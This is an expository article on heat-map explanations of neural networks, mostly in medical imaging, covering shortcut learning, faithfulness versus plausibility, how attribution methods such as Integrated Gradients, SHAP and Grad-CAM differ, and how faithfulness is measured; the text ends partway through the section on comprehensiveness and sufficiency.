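# Feature-highlighting explanations and the safe deployment of neural networks

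## Heat maps and the claim that they make deployment safer

Feature-highlighting explanations mark the parts of an input that mattered most to a neural network's decision. For images, they are usually heat maps, which lay colour over the picture. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) opens with a typical example, a chest X-ray that a network has diagnosed with pneumonia, with a coloured patch over the areas "most indicative" of the disease.

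An attribution method scores each part of the input (a pixel, a region, a word) by how much it contributed to the output, and software draws the scores as colours. Most heat maps are post hoc explanations, computed for a model that is already trained. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), a framework for medical imaging, contrasts these with explanations built into a model's design.

Advocates of heat maps argue that people will deploy a network more safely if they can see why it made a decision. Their argument is based on a real weakness in how networks are usually checked.

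### Why a high test score is not enough

CheXNet is a classifier, a program that assigns inputs to categories. It learned to recognise pneumonia from a training set of 98,637 labelled X-rays rather than from hand-written rules. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusted the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the labels. The team then tested CheXNet on a test set of 420 X-rays from other patients. It scored 0.435 on F1, a measure that combines the share of its pneumonia diagnoses that are correct with the share of pneumonia cases it detects. Four radiologists averaged 0.387 on the same X-rays.

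A test on fresh images shows that a network has done more than memorise its training set, but not which features it relies on. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. The rule relies on a feature that correlates with the label but has no real connection to the task, such as the grass around most photographed cows. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon in one of the other two corners. A network can solve this task by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position, and all three rules pass a test on pictures with the same layout. When the team moved the shapes around, the network did no better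 than guessing, so it had learned position.

Differences between hospitals provide shortcuts of this kind. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt the CheXNet model and trained it on X-rays from two hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, while at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) 1.2% were. On a pooled test of new images from both systems, the network reached an AUC of 0.931, where AUC is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. On images from Indiana University it reached 0.815. Ranking patients only by hospital, without using the X-rays, would have scored 0.861 on the pooled test. The network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the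 NIH images alone, so a good part of the 0.931 probably came from telling the two hospital systems apart.

To test that interpretation, the team built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 at Indiana. When almost all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 on the pooled test and lowered it to 0.641 at Indiana. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the gap is far larger than chance would explain.

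Recent work has found more such cases. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists networks that use chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung and a scanner's identity to predict hip fracture. It also warns that a shortcut in a large pre-trained model can spread to every application built on it. Chest drains are a treatment, so a network that relies on them may miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department. Rajpurkar and colleagues' heat maps include one of a patient with a collapsed lung and a chest drain. In the caption, they credit the network with detecting the abnormal lung, but they report no test of whether the drain contributed.

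Trials in real use could expose these failures, but they are rare. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a news report on an analysis by an MIT team, US regulators had cleared 1,059 AI devices for radiology by 5 December 2025, and three of them had a registered trial. Without trials, advocates look to explanations for assurance that a model that scores well on tests will also work on a ward.

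### The premise and its three links

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made this case in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, a method that explains one output of any classifier by fitting a simpler model around it. In their example, a doctor uses software that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can use their knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction. They wrote that explanations help people trust and use machine learning effectively "if the explanations are faithful and intelligible", a condition that later writers have often dropped.

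The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) objects that aiming to get people to trust a model favours explanations that confirm correct predictions and neglects those that expose wrong ones. This is a fair reading of the sentence, but it is less fair to the paper it criticises, which includes an experiment testing whether people would notice that a classifier of wolves and huskies was deliberately bad.

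The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) worded its goal more carefully when it launched a four-year programme on explainable AI in May 2017. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give the goal as enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Users can trust a system too much or too little, and the programme's evaluation plan allowed for both. In that plan, an explanation shapes the user's mental model of the system. The mental model and the system's recommendation then help or harm performance on the task, and the resulting trust may or may not be warranted. The programme planned to measure each of these separately in experiments with people.

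The plan shows how much the premise contains. For a heat map to make deployment safer, three things have to hold:

1. The map is faithful: it highlights what the network actually used.
2. The reader learns something true about the network from it.
3. The reader's decisions improve as a result.

A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) said the heat map raised their confidence "because I can see what it saw". The radiologist assumed that the colours show what the network used, but confidence in the map is not evidence that they do.

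A faithful explanation also does not guarantee that anyone learns from it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a complete list of a network's parameters would be perfectly faithful but useless to a human reader. Zech and colleagues' version of CheXNet had 6,963,081 parameters. A heat map can also mark the right region without showing which feature the network used there. *Mask of Truth* (2025), a study of shortcuts in medical images, warns that a network for eye photographs may focus on the correct region but still use the wrong feature within it.

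*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies a gap in the explanations given by text classifiers that first select some words and then decide from those words alone. The field accepts such highlights as faithful because the deciding component receives nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a second classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For one model that sorted news into four topics, it guessed the model's decision 41.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This does not prove that the model passed its answer along in the pattern of highlights, but nothing in the design prevents it, and a reader could not detect it by studying the highlighted words.

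### Who reads the map

Two kinds of user, developers and operators, depend on these explanations. A developer uses them to decide whether to release a model. An operator, such as a radiologist, a judge or a DARPA intelligence analyst, uses them to decide whether to accept a released model's answer in a particular case. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly distinguished trusting a model from trusting a prediction.

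A heat map seems to suit the operator, because each map explains one output. The developer needs a general conclusion and has to infer it from a sample of maps. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed an algorithm that picks a small, varied set of cases to inspect, because people don't have time to inspect thousands. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, assign explanations of single predictions to people who will review every decision, and summaries of the whole model to people who must validate it before it runs without review.

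The two users also make different mistakes. If a developer misses a shortcut, it reaches every hospital that buys the product, whereas an operator's mistake affects one patient at a time. The operator mistake that most worries safety researchers is overreliance, which means accepting the model's answer when it is wrong. The two users want different things from an explanation, too. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a developer can use highlights to tell whether the model used the wrong part of the input or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, and these errors need different repairs. An operator who does not know the correct answer can only judge whether the highlighted part seems sensible, so the operator's trust depends heavily on how the map looks.

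### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms for this problem come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasons. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because legal consequences follow from a false belief about the model.

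Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by eye whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

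A heat map that helps users make better decisions may still not describe the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this map because coloured punctuation would make them suspicious, yet every map would be false as an account of the model. An operator might still be glad to have such a system, but it would mislead a developer trying to repair the classifier, because the coloured words and marks are chosen at random.

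In one of its two senses, plausibility means that a heat map resembles what a person would highlight. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes this as "The model focuses on what a human would focus on". *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a study of a chest X-ray classifier, measured roughly this. Clinicians reviewed 100 of its heat maps and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from images that the network had classified correctly, so the score is little evidence about its errors. The score also does not establish that the network used the coloured regions. As *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains, human expectations are independent of the model, and a model may work in a way that no human would.

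The other sense is persuasion, the power of an explanation to convince a reader that the answer is right. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a reader who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not be persuaded that it is right. They consider pursuing persuasive explanations an ethical issue. Persuasion is most dangerous when the answer is wrong, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found language models' explanations of their own wrong answers persuasive.

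An explanation can increase trust in a classifier without increasing trust in the prediction it explains. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a network labels an acoustic guitar as electric, and LIME highlights the fretboard. The fretboard is a natural thing to highlight, but no reader who can see the guitar will accept the label. Ribeiro and colleagues still say that the explanation "enhances trust" in the classifier, because the mistake looks reasonable.

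### The four combinations

Faithfulness and plausibility vary independently, so an explanation can have both, either or neither. The flu illustration has both if the model does rely on sneezing and headache. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a map that highlights random punctuation marks has neither. Such a map does limited harm, since few readers will believe it, though it may lead some to reject a correct answer.

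Lakkaraju and Bastani built an explanation that was plausible but unfaithful. Their classifier for bail decisions used race and gender. They explained it with a short set of if-then rules that closely reproduced its outputs but were based on factors such as prior jail terms and missed court dates, with no mention of race or gender. This was possible because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information. Participants with a background in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the classifier's own rules. The researchers designed the explanation to mislead, so the result shows that explanations can mislead people in this way but doesn't estimate how often they do.

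Explanations are most useful for safety when they are faithful but implausible, because a faithful map of a bad model should look wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, with 94.0% accuracy on the test set. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. After the researchers removed many such words and retrained the classifier, its accuracy was lower on the original test set, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%.

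An explanation that highlighted religious words would have looked much better but left the defect in place. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports that researchers commonly support an explanation method by showing a few examples that look reasonable. By that standard, the list of header words would have counted against LIME.

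## How a prediction is turned into a heat map

An attribution method for an image classifier usually starts from the network's score for one class, such as pneumonia. Some methods measure how a tiny change in each pixel would affect that score. Others remove parts of the image and run the network again, and still others divide the score among the pixels. These methods measure different quantities, so two of them can both be correct about a network and still produce conflicting maps.

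In the formulas below, f(x) is the score for an input x, and xᵢ is one part of that input, such as a pixel's brightness.

### Tiny changes: the gradient and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, replaced the network with a linear approximation that holds only near the image in question:

f(x) ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where wᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the derivative of the score with respect to pixel i, or how fast the score changes as that pixel gets brighter while the others stay the same. The full list of derivatives is the gradient. Backpropagation, which also works out how to adjust the network's own weights during training, computes the gradient in one backward pass through the network. A colour pixel has red, green and blue values, so it has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest of the three, ignoring signs,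 as the pixel's value in the heat map.

A gradient shows which inputs the score is sensitive to, and these may not be the inputs that produced it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x alone raised the output above 0. This problem is usually called saturation.

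Gradient maps of photographs also look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed an image by an amount too small to see and found that the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply. Their remedy, also called SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n copies of the image, each with fresh random noise:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) × Σ ∂f(x + noise)/∂xᵢ

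Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. The team chose these settings by eye, partly by checking whether the highlights fell on the object and not the background, which is a test of plausibility. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide something true. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that SmoothGrad also adds noise of its own, because the random changes push some pixels, up to about 12.6% in its experiment, outside the range of values an image can have.

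### Dividing up the score: Integrated Gradients and LRP

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The method needs a baseline input x′, an "empty" input for comparison, which for images is usually all black. It fades the picture in from the baseline, computes the gradient at every step, averages these gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's total change:

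IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual image). In the single-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path to x = 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in the input, which is 2, gives a score of 1, equal to the full output.

The scores always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the image, a property called completeness:

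Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since small changes along a path add up to the total change. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the scores add up to roughly the right total, and to use more steps if they don't. Completeness guarantees only the total, so a method that gave the entire change to one arbitrary pixel would also satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore used further axioms to argue that their way of dividing the total is special. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave that argument a new basis after other researchers had found counterexamples.

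Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the score, but works backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give the output neuron a "relevance" equal to f(x). Each neuron k then hands its relevance R(k) to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

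R(i←k) = R(k) × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

In this formula, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k, and the sum covers all the neurons that feed k. If k has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Each neuron adds up the relevance it receives and passes it on until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which is similar to completeness.

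The formula is undefined when the contributions cancel out, because the denominator is then zero. One common fix is to add a small constant, ε, to the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used this rule for the final layer and a different rule for the convolutional layers. Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints that many rules satisfy, so readers can't tell from a caption that mentions only "LRP" how the software computed the map. As a further objection, Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input but receive different scores from LRP.

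A related method, DeepLIFT, has the same weakness. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced the method, which compares the network's output with its output for a reference input and passes the difference back through the network. The reference input serves as the baseline.

### Regions: Grad-CAM

The methods so far can score individual pixels. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that scores regions. It works on convolutional networks, which were the standard design for images at the time. These networks turn a picture into a stack of feature maps, which are grids that each record where one learned pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layers, the pattern may be part of an object.

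Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A₁, A₂, … from the last convolutional layer and finds how strongly the class score depends on each one, by averaging the gradient over all Z cells of the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂f/∂Aₖ(cell)

It then adds the feature maps together with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The result shows where the network found patterns that, on average, raise the score for this class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for each class covers the matching animal. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative totals because those regions probably belong to other classes, and they found that keeping them made the maps spill beyond the object. The reader therefore sees only the evidence for the diagnosis and none of the evidence against it.

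For two networks that were common at the time, the grid L has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Software stretches the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with intermediate values. Grad-CAM therefore produces smooth blobs. Their soft outlines come from the interpolation, so a reader can't use those outlines to tell whether the network relied on a small lesion or on the tissue next to it.

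### Removing parts: occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Other methods need no gradients and treat the network as a sealed box. The simplest is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The score for a region is the drop:

occlusion score = f(x) − f(x with the region covered)

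One picture showed a Pomeranian with a ball. When a square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, lettering on the bodywork produced the strongest response in the last convolutional layer, but the classification depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network is therefore not enough to show that a feature influenced the answer.

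Occlusion covers one region at a time. LIME covers many at once, in random combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues cut the image into patches of similar pixels, called super-pixels, and make copies with a random selection of patches greyed out. They run the network on every copy and then fit a simple linear model g that predicts the network's output from which patches are present. LIME chooses the g that minimises

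Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is a copy of the image and z′ is its list of present and absent patches. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) makes copies count for more when their distance D from the original is small, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity, in practice by limiting g to a fixed number of patches (ten in the photograph examples). The weight of each patch in g determines its colour on the map.

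Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways this method can fail. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no patch explains the label, because greying out one patch doesn't change the tone of the others. The network may also behave too irregularly near the image for any linear model to fit. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled copies and showing the result to the user, which would at least warn of a poor approximation.

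SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its scores from game theory. The Shapley value is a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the parts of the input and the winnings are the network's output. Imagine adding the parts one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the output changes when part i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

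φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all parts, |F| is the number of parts, and the sum runs over every set S of parts that does not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The second is the change in the output when i is added to S. The values add up to the output minus the output with every part missing, which is SHAP's version of completeness.

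The number of sets doubles with each extra part, so an image with 20 super-pixels has more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of these sets. It fits a linear model, as LIME does, but uses weights π derived to reproduce Shapley values. Most networks also can't accept an input with parts missing, so the software has to fill the gaps. Lundberg and Lee define a missing part by averaging over the values it might take given the parts that are present. To make this practical, they assume that the parts are independent of one another, which is false for neighbouring patches of a photograph.

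### Two hospital tags: a worked example

A network with two inputs is enough to show how far these methods can diverge. Shrikumar and colleagues use one that computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ represent two hospital tags on an X-ray, with 1 meaning present and 0 meaning absent, and that the score for pneumonia is f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). With no tags, f(0, 0) = 1 − 1 = 0. With either tag alone, f(1, 0) = f(0, 1) = 1 − 0 = 1. With both, f(1, 1) = 1 − max(0, −1) = 1. The network has learned a shortcut, diagnosing pneumonia whenever it finds at least one tag. If an X-ray has both tags, how much did each one matter?

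**Gradient.** At (1, 1) the expression 1 − x₁ − x₂ equals −1. A tiny change to either input leaves it negative, so the output stays the same and both gradients are 0. SmoothGrad also gives almost exactly 0, because noise of 10% to 20% rarely brings the sum of the inputs below 1.

With occlusion, covering the first tag gives f(0, 1) = 1 and covering the second gives f(1, 0) = 1. Neither changes the output, so both tags score 0.

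**LRP.** In the simplest network that computes f, the inputs reach the output through a single neuron, which is switched off at (1, 1). With ε in the denominator, LRP passes no relevance through that neuron, so both tags get 0.

**Integrated Gradients** with a baseline of (0, 0) follows a path through the points (α, α). Along this path, f equals 1 − max(0, 1 − 2α), which rises until α = 0.5 and is then flat. The gradient for each tag is 1 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, so it averages 0.5. Each tag changes by 1 from the baseline, so its score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

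A tag's **Shapley value** is its average contribution over the two possible orders in which the tags can be added. Whichever tag is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each tag's Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

LIME can give any score between these answers. If it is fitted to the four possible copies once each (both tags, the first only, the second only, neither) without the complexity penalty, each tag scores a/(1 + a), where a = exp(−1/σ²) is the weight of a copy with one tag missing. The score is 0.02 when σ = 0.5 and 0.27 when σ = 1, and it approaches 0.5 as σ grows.

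| Method | What its scores measure | Scores for the two tags |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change | 0 and 0 |
| SmoothGrad | The same effect, averaged over noisy copies | Almost 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | Effect of removing one part | 0 and 0 |
| LRP | Share of the output, passed back neuron by neuron | 0 and 0 |
| LIME | Weight in a simple model of the network near this input | Between 0 and 0.5 each |
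| Integrated Gradients | Share of the change from the baseline, along a straight path | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| SHAP | Average effect of adding the part, over all orders | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | Regions with patterns that push the score up | Not applicable (no feature maps) |

The same network and X-ray can therefore give the answer "neither tag matters" or "both tags matter", depending on the quantity measured. Every number in the table is correct for its quantity, but either answer could mislead a developer. They might see two zeros, conclude that the network ignores the tags, and release it. If they saw 0.5 and 0.5 instead, they might expect erasing one tag to halve the score, but the score wouldn't change. They would have to erase both tags together to find out what the network does.

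Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, evaluated at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, since it is the smaller one along the whole path. Shapley values give 0.5 to each, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, wrote that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

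### From scores to colours

Software then turns the scores into a picture, and Smilkov and colleagues found that how it does this can strongly affect the impression the map gives.

A heat map can keep the signs of the scores or show only their absolute values. In photographs, the sign of a gradient often depends on the background. A dark ball on a bright background gives negative values, and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps of photographs by taking absolute values, but this gives evidence for and against the class the same colour. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and in one image the scores were positive around the edges of the lesions and negative inside them. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. A map of absolute values would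 have highlighted the lesion without showing this difference between its edges and its inside.

The colour scale also affects how the map looks. A few pixels usually have far higher gradients than the rest, and if the scale stretches to fit them, the map may come out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the scores at the 99th percentile, which gives about 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 image the same top colour, however much their scores differ. Software may also rescale each map to a fixed range, as in the study of tissue images, where scores run from −1 to 1. If it stretches every map to fill the range, a map of weak scores looks as vivid as a map of strong ones.

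Colours have no fixed meaning in heat maps. The tissue study uses red for evidence in favour of a class and blue for evidence against it. Selvaraju and colleagues show evidence for the class in red in their Grad-CAM maps, but in blue in the occlusion maps of the same figure. Sundararajan and colleagues use red for positive scores in text, but green for positive scores and red for negative ones in the eye images.

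Some programs multiply the scores by the image, which gives sharper maps. Smilkov and colleagues warn that part of the sharpness may come from the image, because an edge in the image can appear in the map even if the scores have no edge there. Multiplication also hides black pixels, which have the value 0. Even if a network correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will not highlight the ball.

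Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same blind spot, since a black pixel matches the baseline and must score 0. This could matter on chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung leaves a pocket of air that looks dark. Sundararajan and colleagues note that random noise also works as a baseline but that black may give cleaner edges, which is again a judgement about looks. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues sometimes averaged the results over several baselines made by shuffling the original sequence. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In the example of the two tags, a baseline that still contains one tag already has an output of 1, so there is no change to divide between the tags and both scores fall from 0.5 to 0.

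### How often methods disagree, and what practitioners do about it

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, investigated how much these differences matter in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 (88%) almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, 21 (84%) often found that the methods disagreed, and 24 said that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. The interviewees considered two explanations to disagree if they differed in the top features, the order of those features, or whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.

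The team turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement, for instance, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both. They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on tables of personal data, news text and photographs.

For a network that sorted news by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored segments of the picture or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored segments taken from existing annotations, shared 95% of their top features. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, so a pixel's rank under one method gave practically no information about its rank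 under the other. Agreement is much easier to reach with segments because there are so few of them to rank.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, as with the two hospital tags. On the personal data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Krishna and colleagues report the split without explaining it. It matches a difference in the formulas, since only gradient × input and Integrated Gradients multiply by the input or by its distance from a baseline. A user who sees only two conflicting lists has no easy way to tell this kind of disagreement from a mistake.

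To learn how people choose, the team showed pairs of explanations to 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. The explanations concerned a network that rated defendants as high or low risk from seven facts about them. In 68% of the responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in 7.0%. Their most common reason (33%) was that one method was better in general, because of its theory or because its paper was more recent. They also chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, meaning the more plausible one (32%), or said that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23%).

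Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule for settling disagreements or no way to settle them. This figure comes from the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but it suggests that the field had no standard procedure.

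*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them, with a setting that controls how much disagreement remains. Users would see fewer conflicting explanations, but the training would change the network itself, and agreement between two methods does not prove that either is faithful.

### Which methods are in use

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Many studies used several methods, so they counted 101 uses. Grad-CAM was the most frequent with 20, followed by SHAP with 9 and Integrated Gradients and LIME with 6 each. Plain gradient maps had 5, SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT 4 each, and LRP and occlusion 2 each. The count covers research studies, not products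 on the market, so it is only a rough guide to what hospitals use. Krishna and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM among the six methods they compared, so their figures don't cover the method used most often in these studies.

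## How faithfulness is measured

Nobody has the true explanation of a network's decision to compare a heat map with, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly. They remove the parts of the input that a map ranks highest and watch the output, build artificial data in which they know the informative features, or compare maps with outlines that people drew. (Another check, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, scrambles the network's weights to see whether the map changes, but it can only rule a method out.)

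### Deletion and insertion

Removal tests go back to Bach and colleagues' work on LRP. The best-known versions are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed in *RISE*.

Deletion starts from the intact image, removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, and records the network's score at each step. If the map is right about what the network used, the score should fall quickly. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.9, and two maps rank the same three regions in different orders:

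| Regions removed | Score, map A's order | Score, map B's order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Two | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.625 |

Map A has the lower average, so it scores as more faithful. Both columns end at 0.1 because the whole X-ray is blank by then. Real tests use many more steps and report the area under the curve, which is the same idea as the average.

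Insertion starts from the blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher average is better. If map B ranks the three regions in the opposite order to map A, the insertion results can be read from the same table. Adding regions in map A's order gives the scores in map B's column from bottom to top (0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9), which average 0.625. Map B's insertion average is 0.40, so map A scores better on this test too. The two tests can disagree about other pairs of maps, or when they fill the removed regions differently.

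The choice of filler can distort the result. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the first region to appear on a plain canvas is oval, the network may confidently answer "balloon". They therefore start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which also gave every method a higher score. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often use the surroundings to guess what a small blurred patch contains. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours, and found that such details can significantly change how faithful a method appears.

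The shape of a map also affects its score. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they add useful secondary detail early. The paper favors deletion because the first steps of that test stay close to the real image. The paper's own method also scores best on deletion, while Petsiuk and colleagues' method scores best on insertion.

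Some recent methods optimise these scores directly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) both train a network to produce maps that do well on deletion or insertion. If a network reacts oddly to half-blank images, this training may find maps that exploit the oddity. The approach makes sense if the scores measure faithfulness, but Møller and colleagues describe verifying attribution maps as an open research question.

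### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Text has its own versions of these tests. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced them in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. The tests apply to a set of highlighted words R in a text x, where s is the probability the model gives to its original answer:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

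sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's prediction depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency, despite the name, means that the highlighted words alone produce nearly the same probability as the full text.

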